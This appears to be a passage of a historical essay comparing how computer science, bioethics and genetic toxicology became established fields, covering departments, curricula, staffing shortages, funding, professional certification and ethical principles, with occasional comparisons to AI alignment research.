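NSF started with divisions for physics, chemistry and biology but none for computing. At first it mostly bought computers for other scientists, and it spent $66 million on campus computing centres between 1958 and 1970. Its first grants for computer science theory came from the mathematics programme in 1955 and supported recursion theory, the study of what a machine could compute in principle.

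Academics disagreed about whether computing deserved its own department. Mathematicians could claim the theory and electrical engineers could claim the machines, which seemed to leave only programming, and many professors thought students could pick that up in a few weeks. Sceptics also objected that sciences study nature, whereas people make computers. Allen Newell, Alan Perlis and Herbert Simon of Carnegie replied in a 1967 letter to *Science* that there can be a science to explain any phenomena, including the many that computers produce.

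The argument over what computer science was continued long after universities began setting up departments. Purdue founded the first in the United States in 1962, Stanford and Carnegie followed in 1965, and MIT in 1968. Kent Curtis of NSF complained in 1982 that the foundation had until recently classed computer scientists under mathematics. It still left MIT and Berkeley out of its statistics on computer science departments, he explained in *Computer Manpower*, because their departments' names began with "electrical engineering". In 1989 Denning, Comer and colleagues were still asking in *Computing as a Discipline* whether computer science was a science, a branch of engineering or merely a technology. A new field can apparently hire people before it settles what it is.

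A new department has to decide what to teach. In 1968 an ACM committee published Curriculum 68, which described 22 courses, from a first course in computing to compilers (programs that translate other programs into machine instructions) and artificial intelligence. A mathematics professor whose dean wanted a computing degree could start from this list instead of inventing one, much as a biologist could learn phage methods from Mark Adams's review. The National Research Council credits Curriculum 68 with influencing many of the departments founded in the 1970s. NSF also paid for conferences and studies on what to teach.

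The number of departments in the United States and Canada that granted doctorates in computing rose from 6 in 1965 to 56 in 1975 and 148 in 1995. American universities awarded 89 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1966 and 42,000 in 1986. They awarded 19 doctorates in 1966 and 399 in 1986, according to the NSF count that the National Academies reprinted. Over those twenty years, annual bachelor's degrees grew about 470-fold and doctorates about 21-fold, although universities expected people with doctorates to teach the undergraduates.

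The high-status insiders Frickel and Gross describe are easier to find in computer science than in the phage group. Simon was a leading scholar of organisations before he worked on computers, and the mathematician John von Neumann, who built an influential early machine at Princeton, was already famous. But they had earned their standing in other disciplines, and they seem to have been more excited by computers than unhappy with their original fields. The proposition may overstate the role of grievance, since a new instrument that existing departments don't know what to do with can also start a movement.

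### How employers chose programmers

In the 1950s and early 1960s, companies needed programmers but hardly anyone had a computing degree, so they used tests to try to identify people who could learn to program. The most popular was IBM's Programmer Aptitude Test, which asked applicants to continue number series, find patterns in diagrams and solve arithmetic word problems. IBM also let its customers use a version, so a bank that had ordered its first computer could test its own staff before the machine arrived.

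SDC surveyed 500 organisations in 1962 and received 250 replies. Of these, 137 reported using tests to select programmers or trainees, and together they used more than 60 different tests. Only three had checked whether their tests predicted job performance.

Employers also considered personality when hiring programmers. Nathan Ensmenger's *Programmer aptitude?*, part of a historian's website about early programmers, quotes advice to employers to "look for the chess player, the solver of mathematical puzzles". In the mid-1960s the psychologists William Cannon and Dallis Perry gave this idea some statistical support. They studied 1,378 programmers, 186 of them women, using a standard questionnaire about which activities and occupations people like. Programmers tended to enjoy solving puzzles and to dislike activities involving close personal interaction. Cannon and Perry turned the answers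 into a scale to measure how closely an applicant's interests resembled a programmer's.

An employer could use the scale to check whether applicants resembled the people already in the job, but not whether other people would do it worse. If earlier tests had selected people who liked puzzles, a survey of programmers would show that they liked puzzles, which would give the next employer more reason to select for it.

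Ensmenger argues that such tests and profiles helped to make programming a masculine occupation. They rewarded mathematical training, which more men had, and favoured unsociable puzzle-solvers, whom employers usually pictured as men. This probably happened at some companies, but there is reason to doubt that it explains much of the shortage of women in computing. Nearly half of the organisations in the SDC survey used no tests, and the rest used so many different ones that no single profile can have controlled entry. Labour was also scarce, so companies had good reason not to turn away capable applicants.

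The degree data are harder to reconcile with the argument. According to the US Department of Education, women earned about 14 percent of computing bachelor's degrees in 1971 but about 38 percent of those in mathematics, so favoring people who liked mathematics was not enough to keep women out. Women's share of computing degrees rose to about 37 percent in 1984, well after the tests had spread, and then began a long decline. Around the same time, home computers, which parents bought more often for boys, gave some students a head start, and departments began to turn students away. Either change could explain the timing of the decline better than a test from the 1950s.

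None of this shows that the tests were fair, because a woman with a degree could still face a biased recruiter. It would be better to compare the pass rates of men and women who took the same test for the same job with how well those hired later performed. Few employers seem to have collected this data.

### The staffing crisis around 1980

By the late 1970s universities were struggling to keep the people they had trained. In November 1978 NSF held a workshop on experimental computer science, the field in which researchers build large systems and measure how they behave. The workshop led to the Feldman report, named after Jerome Feldman, one of its editors. According to Bell, Galler and colleagues in *Rejuvenating experimental computer science*, the organisers had asked every American department that granted doctorates for comments. Equipment was a large part of the problem. A National Academies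 panel found soon afterwards that the best-equipped universities matched industry in raw computing power, but few had the specialised machines of the strong industrial laboratories, such as robot arms and speech-analysis hardware.

The heads of computer science departments met at Snowbird, Utah, in July 1980. According to a summary of the *ACM president's letter* of June 1981, 56 of the 83 departments that granted doctorates in the United States and Canada sent representatives, and everyone at the meeting endorsed a report on the crisis. Eric Roberts, who chaired the new department at Wellesley College in those years, quotes the report's main figures in *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?* Universities produced 248 doctorates in computer science in 1979, but fewer than 100 of the graduates chose academic careers, although more than 650 academic posts were available. The number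 of computer science faculty with doctorates rose only from 805 to 837 in four years, while undergraduate demand grew by 15 to 20 percent a year.

That is nearly seven posts for each new candidate, but the ratio overstates the shortage at the leading departments. In *Eating Our Seed Corn* (1981), the ACM's president, Peter Denning, reported that 53 of them had an average of 3.6 posts to fill in 1979–80 and filled 2.5, or about 70 percent. Some of these hires must have come from other universities, which would have left vacancies there. Small colleges had more trouble hiring. Wellesley made six offers in 1982–83 before anyone accepted, and at Southeast Missouri State University none of the 13 people who taught computer science had a doctorate in it.

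Companies paid more, but Curtis reported that salary was not the main reason people gave for moving to industry. In an NSF survey, they more often cited "institutional disincentives", such as insecure jobs, heavy teaching and poor support for research on large systems. Many universities then made these problems worse. Of those that NSF surveyed about rising demand, 80 percent had increased teaching loads and 35 percent said faculty had less opportunity for research. Graduate students who saw their supervisors working under these conditions had another reason to take jobs in industry.

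Curtis thought companies had a shortage of computer staff but no crisis, because they could hire a physicist or an economist and teach programming on the job. Universities would accept only people with doctorates. This requirement made computer science look like a proper discipline, but it also made teachers very hard to replace because a doctorate took years to complete.

The department heads asked for better equipment, funding for doctoral students throughout their studies, and more faculty posts. The Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories, believes they got a quick response largely because they agreed with one another. NSF spent about $54 million between 1981 and 1985 on a new programme that mainly paid for equipment but also helped departments recruit and keep staff. Companies also gave grants, including some only for doctoral students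 who promised to pursue academic careers, and worked together to limit the poaching of staff and students. Nearly 400 teachers from other disciplines took retraining courses in the summer of 1984 alone. These courses lasted from two weeks to three years part-time.

It was not enough for the undergraduates, and around 1984 many departments began to limit admission to the major. At Berkeley, only students with perfect grades could get in. By 1994, the number of bachelor's degrees in computer science had fallen 42 percent from its peak. Roberts blames the limits, since students still wanted to study computing and companies still wanted to hire them. He adds that the limits made students competitive and sometimes angry, and teaching much less enjoyable. He left Wellesley for a research laboratory.

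Doctorates did recover, though people disagree about how far. The Computing Research Association counted about 1,000 in 1990, four times the number in 1980. NSF counted 218 in 1980 and 612 in 1989, which is less than three times as many. The National Research Council gives figures for where new graduates went:

| Year | New doctorates with known jobs | Went to universities | Went to industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
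| 1970 | 103 | 58 (56%) | 37 (36%) |
| 1975 | 242 | 137 (57%) | 69 (29%) |
| 1985 | 412 | 191 (46%) | 145 (35%) |
| 1990 | 857 | 343 (40%) | 355 (41%) |
| 1995 | 776 | 285 (37%) | 375 (48%) |

Between 1975 and 1990, the share of graduates who took university jobs fell from 57 to 40 percent, but the number who did so rose from 137 to 343. The remedies therefore seem to have worked by producing more graduates, not by making academic careers more attractive than industrial ones. By the late 1990s, the Computing Research Association saw signs of another shortage and warned that companies would find it harder to restrain themselves because many more of them were hiring.

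Frickel and Gross are right that a movement needs money and jobs, and of their propositions this one has the most support in this case. But they treat resources as something a movement gains access to, as if more were always better. Computer scientists had so many job offers that their own departments could not compete, and a field can lose its teachers this way even when all other signs of its health look excellent.

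### AI professors and industry

Artificial intelligence has brought the problem back. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 percent of new AI doctorates in North America went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 percent in 2004. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at the universities that lost them later founded fewer AI companies and raised less money for them. The effect was clearest when the university lost a tenured professor or a specialist in deep learning, the method behind most of AI's recent progress. This is consistent with students learning from the professors who leave, but companies may also have recruited most heavily from universities already in decline.

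Whether a university can now find enough computer scientists depends on the kind of university. *Resources for the CS Capacity Crisis*, a Stanford web page, reports about five times as many open faculty posts as candidates. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) finds that the supply of doctorates largely keeps up with demand for research faculty at leading universities, but not with demand at universities that mainly teach. The National Academies also name AI and security as the expertise in greatest demand. The two accounts are compatible, and the pattern resembles that of 1980, when leading departments filled most of their posts and Southeast Missouri State could not afford anyone with the right doctorate.

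Equipment is again one of industry's attractions, because the largest AI models need more computing power than any university can buy. NSF's equipment programme of the early 1980s cost an average of about $11 million a year for all the departments it supported combined. A similar programme would now cost far more, and AI companies, which also employ many alignment researchers, have little reason to wait for it.

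### Programmers without a licence

Computer scientists won departments, doctorates and a place among the sciences, but they never gained control over who may write software. Programmers don't need a licence, unlike doctors or civil engineers who sign off bridges. *Computer Science* (Denning, 1999) separates the discipline, a body of knowledge, from the profession, which looks after other people's concerns with computing. The discipline did much better than the profession at setting standards for its own members.

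Several groups tried to make programming a formal profession. The Data Processing Management Association, which represented managers of business computing, introduced a certificate in 1962, but few employers insisted on it. In 1968 a NATO conference in Germany popularised the term "software engineering", partly in the hope that programmers would become as reliable as other engineers. Some writers have treated the conference as the start of programming's shift from a craft to an engineering discipline. Thomas Haigh's *Dijkstra's Crisis* (2010) notes that such accounts tend to separate the conference from the history of computer science, the field many of its participants came from. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, but the ACM decided the following year that licensing was premature. American engineering boards introduced a national licensing exam in 2013 and dropped it in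 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

Part of the reason is that experts could not agree on what a competent programmer must know, a problem bioethicists also faced when they later tried to certify ethics consultants. But employers' need for staff probably mattered more. A licence would have kept out the physicists, economists and self-taught programmers whom companies relied on, and most of those companies saw no problem that required one. Universities could enforce a credential for professors because they did the hiring. The ACM helped to create a board that accredits undergraduate programmes in computer science, but their graduates still compete for jobs with people who never took a computer science course.

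## Bioethics: from theologians and philosophers to a profession

In the early 1960s, doctors in Seattle could keep people with failed kidneys alive with regular dialysis, but they had many more patients than machines. They let a committee of local citizens, including a minister, a banker and a housewife, choose who would get treatment. Neither the doctors nor the committee members had any training in deciding whether a father of three should come before a bachelor. Twenty years later, hospitals could consult bioethicists, who specialised in the moral questions that medicine and biology raise. Many of the first bioethicists were theologians or philosophers. Unlike computer scientists, who had to persuade universities that a new subject existed, they took over a subject that doctors already regarded as their own.

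### The vacuum in American medicine

The philosopher Robert Baker argues in *Before Bioethics* (2013) that American doctors had neglected medical ethics for decades before outsiders took it up. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a code of ethics in 1847. According to Mohr's review of the book, *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, Baker thinks the AMA's leaders later used the code to persecute rivals, including well-educated homeopaths. Members revolted, and a 1903 revision left each doctor to interpret the profession's standards alone. From then until the 1970s, the AMA avoided authoritative statements on moral questions.

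New machines and a series of scandals raised moral questions that organised medicine could not answer. In 1972 Americans learned that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. Legislators, judges and officials turned for guidance to what Baker calls a hodgepodge of ex-theologians, lawyers, philosophers and others.

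The best evidence for this account is Baker's comparison with Europe, where hospitals had the same machines and faced the same choices. In passages that Muehlhauser quotes, Baker says the Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated euthanasia practices with the legal authorities without a major role for bioethicists. The British National Health Service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients and avoided a public argument about it. European medical societies had never stopped giving moral guidance, so governments kept treating them as the authority. The contrast was weaker by 1982, when the British government asked a philosopher, Mary Warnock, to chair its inquiry into test-tube babies, even though British doctors had not abandoned medical ethics.

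Mohr finds the argument largely persuasive but complains that Baker never makes clear who belonged to "the American medical profession". Baker also says almost nothing about whether formal codes changed how ordinary doctors behaved. If they didn't, the AMA's silence mattered less than Baker thinks. Some doctors did speak up about ethics, but nobody could speak for all of them when Congress asked. Henry Beecher, a Harvard professor of anaesthesia, published a list of 22 ethically dubious experiments in 1966. Two years later he chaired the committee, mostly of doctors, that proposed treating the permanent loss of brain function as death.

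According to Baker, the outsiders kept their authority because their answers "worked". Informed consent, for example, gave researchers a procedure they could follow. Hospitals got some legal protection, and patients felt safer because the rules came from people who seemed to have no stake in the outcome.

### Two institutes

Daniel Callahan took a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard because he wanted to ask what makes a good life. In an essay The Hastings Center published for its fiftieth anniversary, he recalled one of his professors telling him, "We don't do that kind of thing now." He became a magazine editor instead, and while writing a book on abortion he noticed how often medical magazines ran articles on new ethical problems.

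In 1969 Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center on the second floor of Callahan's house outside New York. Neither had run an organisation or raised money before. Early funders included John D. Rockefeller III, Elizabeth Dollard, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. The centre hired researchers, held workshops, invited visiting scholars and started the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's leading journal.

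André Hellegers, an obstetrician, founded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971 at Georgetown, a Catholic university in Washington, with $1.35 million from the Joseph P. Kennedy, Jr. Foundation. *Bioethics Centers*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the Hastings Center avoided academic ties for fear of losing its mixture of disciplines, while the Kennedy Institute set up professorships and ran a degree programme with Georgetown's philosophy department. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. It also built a research library and edited an encyclopedia of bioethics, so doctors and lawyers new to the field had somewhere to look things up.

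The Hastings Center was better placed to bring people who already had careers into bioethics, while the Kennedy Institute was better placed to train people who were starting out. A philosopher who spent 1984 at Hastings wrote, in a comment on Callahan's essay, that affiliation with the centre alone gave people enough legitimacy to get job offers from medical schools.

Churches also helped the field organise. In 1965, a Methodist and Presbyterian committee began discussions that led to the Society for Health and Human Values, which the Russell Sage Foundation helped fund. Like alignment, early bioethics drew many of its members from communities with strong moral commitments.

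Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent only $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without this money, but that the funders were lucky to have so much effect.

### The Belmont Report and the four principles

After the Tuskegee revelations, Congress created a national commission in 1974 to protect people who take part in research. No more than five of its eleven members could be scientists who had done such research. Congress asked the commission to identify basic ethical principles and turn them into guidelines. The commission published them in the 1978 Belmont Report, whose main author was Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute.

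The report sets out three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to obtain informed consent. Beneficence, or doing good, requires them to weigh the risks of a study against its benefits. Justice requires them to choose subjects fairly, so that prisoners and orphans, for instance, don't bear the risks of research that mostly helps other people. American institutions that receive federal money for research on people must have an institutional review board, a committee that checks proposed studies against these requirements.

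In 1979 Beauchamp and James Childress, a scholar of religious ethics, published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which applied a similar approach to medicine as a whole. Its four principles are respect for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Suppose an adult Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life. Beneficence favours giving her the blood and autonomy favours letting her refuse. The book doesn't rank the principles in advance, so a student has to say which should prevail here and why. Critics later named the approach principlism.

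The book appeared just as medical schools were beginning to need a textbook on medical ethics. A 1972 survey found that 15 American schools taught no medical ethics and 56 only touched on it in other courses. Publishers had seen no market for such a book because no school required the subject.

Hospitals needed help too. In 1976 New Jersey's highest court ruled that doctors could withdraw life support from Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a coma, if a hospital ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable chance of recovery. Few hospitals had such a committee. A presidential commission published a model law for setting them up, and in 1988 the main body that accredits American hospitals introduced a standard requiring a committee or an equivalent. Muehlhauser quotes Baker's figures for both changes:

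| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical schools that required a course in medical ethics or bioethics | 1972: none of the 94 that replied | 1984: 84%; 2008: all 59 surveyed |
| Hospitals with an ethics committee | 1983: 4.3% | 1985: 60% |

The jump in committees is suspiciously large for two years. The 1983 survey covered hospitals with more than 200 beds, and the later one may have sampled different hospitals or counted less formal groups. But committees clearly became more common, and almost every American hospital now has one or something similar. Many members had never studied ethics, and the four principles gave them a common vocabulary.

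### From anyone who wants to, to a certificate

The next large source of money was the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA. James Watson, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) part of the project, announced in 1988 that some of its budget would go to ethics. The ethics programme began in 1990 with about 3 percent of the research budget, later raised to 5 percent. It funded studies of questions such as whether insurers should see genetic test results. Bioethicists could now build a research career on federal grants, much as computer scientists had done, though the agency that funded them also funded the science they were supposed to scrutinise.

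In 1998 three organisations, including the Society for Health and Human Values, merged to form the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH). The society had about 1,600 members when Grossman wrote *Bioethics Today and Its History*. Its president, Arthur Derse, replied "Anyone who wants to" when Grossman asked who was giving ethical opinions on television and at hospital bedsides.

This was a problem for hospitals, where an ethics consultant may help a family decide whether to end a patient's life support. The physician Ellen Fox and colleagues reported in 2007 that only about 5 percent of ethics consultants in American hospitals had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. Most consultants were doctors, nurses, social workers, chaplains or administrators. In 1998, ASBH had published a list of core competencies, which included knowledge of ethics and health law and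 skills such as running a difficult meeting, but it decided not to certify consultants. Members disagreed about whether a philosopher with no hospital experience was better qualified than an experienced nurse with no training in philosophy.

ASBH finally introduced a certificate in 2018. Applicants must have a bachelor's degree in any subject and 400 hours of recent experience in healthcare ethics, and must pass a written exam. These rules settled the old dispute by admitting both philosophers and nurses. A written exam can test whether someone knows the law on consent, but not whether they can calm an angry family. Like the programming certificate of 1962, the credential is voluntary, so its value depends on whether hospitals ask for it.

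### Evans on ends and means

The sociologist John Evans (2022) argues in *A Critical History of Bioethics* that government work changed what bioethicists argued about. In the 1960s, scientists and theologians debated ends, such as whether biologists who learned to alter human genes should aim to cure disease, perfect the species or do neither. Once commissions and review boards became the main audience, bioethicists mostly debated means, asking whether a proposed experiment served ends that the Belmont Report had already fixed. For example, a board considering a stem-cell trial for Parkinson's disease will ask whether the volunteers understand the risks, but not whether medicine should try to make everyone live to 120.

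Evans thinks officials preferred fixed principles because Americans distrust officials who use their own judgment. An NIH director who set policy based on personal moral beliefs would cause an outcry, but one who applied principles that all citizens supposedly share would seem to be following rules. A short list of principles also makes decisions look calculable. Doctors could easily accept the list, since they already believed in doing good and avoiding harm.

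In *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics*, Evans argues that theologians lost their place because they wanted to debate which ends to pursue, and review boards had no use for that. Talking about God wasn't the cause, since many had already switched to secular language. One theologian, James Gustafson, complained in the late 1970s that asking whether to cut the power to a particular patient's respirator was not so different from asking whether carpenters' helpers should earn $8.20 or $8.55 an hour. Officials could also reinterpret the theologians' concerns that did reach them. Evans describes how a government commission in the early 1980s took the fear of "playing God" to be a concern about safety.

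Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, replied to an earlier version of the argument, which Evans had based on citation patterns in the literature on human genetic engineering. Wolpe objected that Evans defined bioethicists to exclude anyone who argued about ends. This left out founders of the field such as Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, and even Leon Kass, who was then chairing President George W. Bush's bioethics council. The definition almost guaranteed that bioethics would look shallow. Evans's later work partly meets the objection by dividing the field into hospital consultation, research review, public policy and a wider cultural debate, in which people still argue about ends.

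Wolpe also thought that government commissions in a liberal democracy should probably leave discussion of ultimate ends to newspapers, pulpits and conversations around the watercooler. He was defending the division of labour that Evans describes more than denying that it exists.

Callahan, who had helped to create the field, largely shared Evans's complaint. He came to see principlism as "a kind of blocking function" that kept larger questions out. But *Strategic Ambiguity* (Schütz, 2023) shows that in 1973 he had asked for something like it, a set of shared principles that would help bioethicists reach quick and viable solutions. He also advised them to start from the problems that doctors and scientists believed they faced. So the state was not alone in wanting simple rules. Teachers liked them too, and First Things' *A Matter of Principles?* describes the benefits for teaching as considerable.

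The fate of Kass's council supports Evans more directly. The council spent much of its time debating ends, such as whether doctors should use drugs to improve people who aren't ill. The Obama administration closed it in 2009, and a spokesman said its successor would offer practical policy options. Bioethicists could still argue about the purpose of medicine in books and journals, but they had much less freedom to do so on the committees that could stop an experiment.

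### Company money

Some critics have accused bioethicists of being too lenient with companies that pay them. The bioethicist Carl Elliott made this argument in "Pharma Buys a Conscience", a 2001 article for *The American Prospect*. Drug and biotechnology companies were funding bioethics centres and paying individual bioethicists as advisers. Elliott feared that these advisers would appear to scrutinise the companies but serve to improve their image. A company can choose whom to hire and ignore advice it dislikes, while telling the public that it has consulted experts.

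His best example was Eli Lilly, the maker of Prozac, which gave the Hastings Center $25,000 a year until the *Hastings Center Report* published a group of articles on Prozac in 2000, some of them critical. The episode shows that a company may punish criticism, though the journal published it despite Lilly's funding. The centre could afford to lose the money because it had many other donors. A small university centre with one large corporate sponsor might have been more reluctant to publish.

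Defenders replied that companies make decisions with serious ethical consequences and should get advice before they act. In 2002 a task force that ASBH helped set up judged paid consulting for companies acceptable, but called for disclosure and safeguards for the consultant's independence. Disclosure lets readers discount an opinion, but they still don't know by how much. Reviews of drug trials have found that company-funded studies favour the sponsor's product more often than other studies do. A similar comparison of opinions from bioethicists with and without company funding would be better evidence than either side has offered.

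Hospitals, like companies, have an interest in the answers their ethicists give. A hospital that pays an ethicist's whole salary has more power over that person than Lilly had over Hastings. Evans quotes the historian Charles Rosenberg, who wrote that bioethics had "taken up residence in the belly of the medical whale". Alignment researchers face a similar charge, since many depend on AI companies or a few donors.

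### What bioethicists believe

Until recently nobody knew much about what American bioethicists thought as a group. *Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the Views in Bioethics Survey. The researchers contacted 1,713 people, whom they found mainly through ASBH's conferences and the staff lists of bioethics programmes, and 824 (48 percent) completed the survey. Recruiting this way works well for academic bioethics but probably misses many of the nurses and chaplains who advise hospitals part-time.

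Respondents largely agreed on some questions and were divided on others. About 87 percent considered abortion ethically permissible, and only 15 percent thought the same of paying people for organs such as kidneys. Fifty-nine percent said clinicians may help patients end their own lives. About 82 percent accepted choosing embryos to avoid a somewhat painful medical condition, but 22 percent accepted it for traits such as eye colour.

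Members of the public were less likely to approve of abortion and more likely to approve of paying organ donors. This is awkward for a field whose principles are supposed to express values that everyone shares, though people can share a principle and still disagree about a case. Evans has long complained that nobody checked whether the public holds the four principles. He wants bioethicists to work with social scientists to find out, according to a review in the Catholic magazine Commonweal.

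The survey also found that respondents' general moral commitments predicted their views on particular issues, so a field that recruited people with different commitments would probably give different advice. Pierson and colleagues found bioethicists to be far less diverse than the American population and less diverse than other academic disciplines. Cost may be one reason, as some one-year master's degrees cost nearly $100,000. Pierson told Kusterbeck, a healthcare journalist, that this homogeneity undermines the legitimacy of a field that aims to shape practices affecting everyone. Schonfeld, ASBH's president, replied in *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey* (2024) that the findings were largely unsurprising.

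Efforts to make the field more diverse have since met national political opposition. *Bioethicists Must Push Back Against Assaults on Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion* (Jecker, Caplan and colleagues, 2025) called on the field to resist the attacks on diversity programmes. Callahan had worried in the 1990s that bioethicists were becoming advocates. Taking a side may be right, but it makes it harder for officials on the other side to treat bioethicists as neutral experts.

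### Cuts since 2025

Federal money has become much less reliable since January 2025. *Written Testimony* (Ginexi, 2026), prepared for a congressional committee, counted at least 5,468 NIH grants that the government had terminated or suspended by April 2026. Courts had ordered some grants restored, but more than $450 million was still missing. NIH's overall budget has changed little, but *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (Kim, 2026) reports that experts see deeper disruption than the total shows.

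These figures cover all of NIH, and the loss to bioethics is harder to establish. Heesters, an ethicist in Toronto, wrote of "unimaginable cuts" that affected research and clinical ethics programmes as well as biomedical research. The Greenwall Foundation's *The Future of Bioethics* reports that in autumn 2025 a private foundation that supports the field awarded $284,647 for a two-year study of the damage, led by Sandra Soo-Jin Lee of Columbia University. By summer 2026 her team had mapped NIH's support for bioethics in some detail but was still working out what the National Science Foundation had paused or ended, according to the Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Project Outline*.

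Bioethicists' influence on federal policy was weakening well before the cuts. In *The History and Future of Bioethics* (2011), Evans described a crisis in which policymakers were less willing to take bioethicists' advice and observers complained of rival Democratic and Republican bioethicists. The last presidential bioethics commission closed in 2017, and neither Donald Trump in his first term nor Joe Biden appointed another.

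Teaching and hospital work should be more durable than research that depends on one federal grant after another. Medical schools and hospitals have to satisfy their accreditors whatever happens to research grants, so they will continue to need people who can teach ethics or sit on an ethics committee.

### Insiders who let the outsiders in

Bioethics had the discontented insiders whom Frickel and Gross expect. Beecher attacked the conduct of his own profession, and a doctor helped start each of the two founding institutes. These doctors gave philosophers and theologians access to medicine, as Demerec had given Delbrück access to a biology laboratory. If Baker is right, the medical profession's neglect of the subject mattered at least as much as anyone's discontent, but Frickel and Gross say little about the effects of such neglect.

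There is strong evidence that resources and recruitment sites mattered. Foundations paid for the two institutes before Congress knew it would need them, and the Kennedy Institute already employed Beauchamp when the national commission needed an author. If donors had waited for the Tuskegee scandal, the commission would have had far fewer people to choose from.

Framing also helped bioethics gain acceptance, but it changed the field. Callahan thought bioethics was accepted partly because it proved "a friendly force within medicine". Bioethicists gave officials and doctors a short list of principles that both could use, and within a few years medical students were learning the list as if it were bioethics itself.

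## Genetic toxicology and conservation biology: fields founded to prevent harm

Many of the first bioethicists came from outside the sciences they judged, but the founders of genetic toxicology and conservation biology were scientists who thought their own colleagues were neglecting a danger and wanted to avert it. Genetic toxicologists study how chemicals and radiation damage genes, and the field's founders feared for the health of people who would be born generations later. Conservation biologists study how to stop species and ecosystems from disappearing. Both fields acquired societies, journals and some influence over policy, which suggests that an open moral purpose does not necessarily make other scientists dismiss a field. However, the two fields handled their values in very different ways.

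### A possible "genetic emergency"

In 1941 the geneticist Charlotte Auerbach and the pharmacologist John Robson discovered in Edinburgh that mustard gas causes mutations. For the next 25 years, geneticists used such chemicals to study what genes did, by breaking a gene and seeing what went wrong. Few checked whether the chemicals in food, medicines and pesticides caused mutations. Auerbach later explained that this would have meant testing chemists' hypotheses, which she didn't think would be fun.

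*Chemical Consequences* (Frickel, 2004), a history of genetic toxicology by one of the two sociologists behind the theory of scientific/intellectual movements, describes how this changed. In 1968 James Crow, a geneticist at the University of Wisconsin, published "Chemical Risk to Future Generations" in a public-interest journal. He argued that the most insidious mutagens (chemicals that cause mutations) might be weak ones, because nobody would notice their effects. If a preservative caused a harmful mutation in one of every 10,000 eggs and sperm, no family would see a pattern, but in a country with four million births a year, about 800 more babies each year would carry a new mutation that they could pass on. Crow also warned of a "genetic emergency", in which many people consumed a highly mutagenic product before anyone realised the danger. He called for a register of data on chemicals, better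 tests, routine testing, and monitoring of human populations.

Geneticists knew that some common chemicals damaged the genes of bacteria, yeast and flies, but they had no data on whether the human mutation rate was rising, and they could not say how far results in bacteria applied to people. Alignment researchers face a similar difficulty when they use today's models to predict how more capable ones will behave.

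Some of the founders, including Crow, Joshua Lederberg and James Neel, also hoped, to varying degrees, to rescue a non-racist form of eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity, after the Nazis had discredited it. Frickel suggests that they could use the language of pollution to voice fears about the gene pool that had become hard to express otherwise. This is a reason to examine the founders' motives carefully, but those motives don't affect whether a particular preservative causes mutations.

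### Hollaender's society

The main organiser was Alexander Hollaender, who had built the biology division of the federal Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee into a world centre for radiation research. He stepped down as director in 1966 but stayed as an adviser responsible for symposia and international activities, so he was paid to organise scientists. Federal support for basic research fell by 10 percent in real terms between 1968 and 1971, which gave his former staff a reason to look for work with more obvious benefits to health.

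In early 1969 Hollaender and a few colleagues founded the Environmental Mutagen Society. According to *Reflections on the Origins and Evolution of Genetic Toxicology and the Environmental Mutagen Society*, its charter was to encourage the study of mutagens in the human environment, particularly those that might concern public health. The society cost little to start. A foundation gave 110 shares in an oil company, and members paid $10 a year. Membership grew from 87 in June 1969 to 452 a year later.

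A list from December 1969 names 276 members from 31 departments or disciplines. Forty-four worked in industrial laboratories and 40 lived outside the United States. The 24 officers and councillors were much more alike. Nearly all had trained in genetics, about 70 percent were between 40 and 55, and all those at universities had tenure. None worked for a company that made chemicals or drugs.

No university had a department of genetic toxicology, and toxicology students seldom studied genetics, so the society did much of the work of a department. In the summer of 1971 it helped run a three-day workshop at Brown University, where geneticists, toxicologists and medical researchers learned the available methods for detecting mutations. Marvin Legator, the society's treasurer, then planned a month-long course with lectures in the morning and laboratory work in the afternoon. He could not get funding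 for it, but week-long workshops continued in several countries. Researchers who needed longer training usually got it through postdoctoral fellowships at Oak Ridge and other federal laboratories.

The society also set up the Environmental Mutagen Information Center, a data service at Oak Ridge. Its staff collected published results, summarised them in standard tables, and answered questions free of charge. They received 222 requests in 1972, mostly from researchers but also from city governments and high school students. The journal *Mutation Research*, which began in 1964, added sections for environmental work, reviews and test results between 1973 and 1976.

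New tests probably did most to make the subject accessible to people in other fields. Looking for mutations at particular genes in mice was expensive and took two or three months. The biochemist Bruce Ames developed a test that took two or three days. It uses *Salmonella* bacteria that cannot make histidine, a nutrient they need. A technician mixes the bacteria with the chemical and liver extract, because the liver turns some harmless chemicals into mutagens, and spreads the mixture on a dish with very little histidine. Only bacteria that have mutated back to normal can keep growing, so unusually many colonies are a sign that the chemical causes mutations. Toxicologists could run this test and get the same result as Hollaender, even if they had never thought about harm to future generations.

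Frickel argues that genetic toxicology would not have formed without an organised movement, since laboratories had compared their results very little in thirty years of research on chemical mutagens. His argument is convincing for the workshops, the data service and the tests, but less so for the papers. Their number began to climb steeply in 1968, before the society existed, and researchers published about 2,500 on chemical mutagens in 1972.

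### Neutral in public

Hollaender kept the society away from environmental groups. When the Natural Resources Defense Council apparently asked for information on mutagens, he proposed to make clear that the society would only provide information and would not help develop any "action program". A committee advised against certifying laboratories or endorsing tests. The society's tax exemption also limited how much it could lobby.

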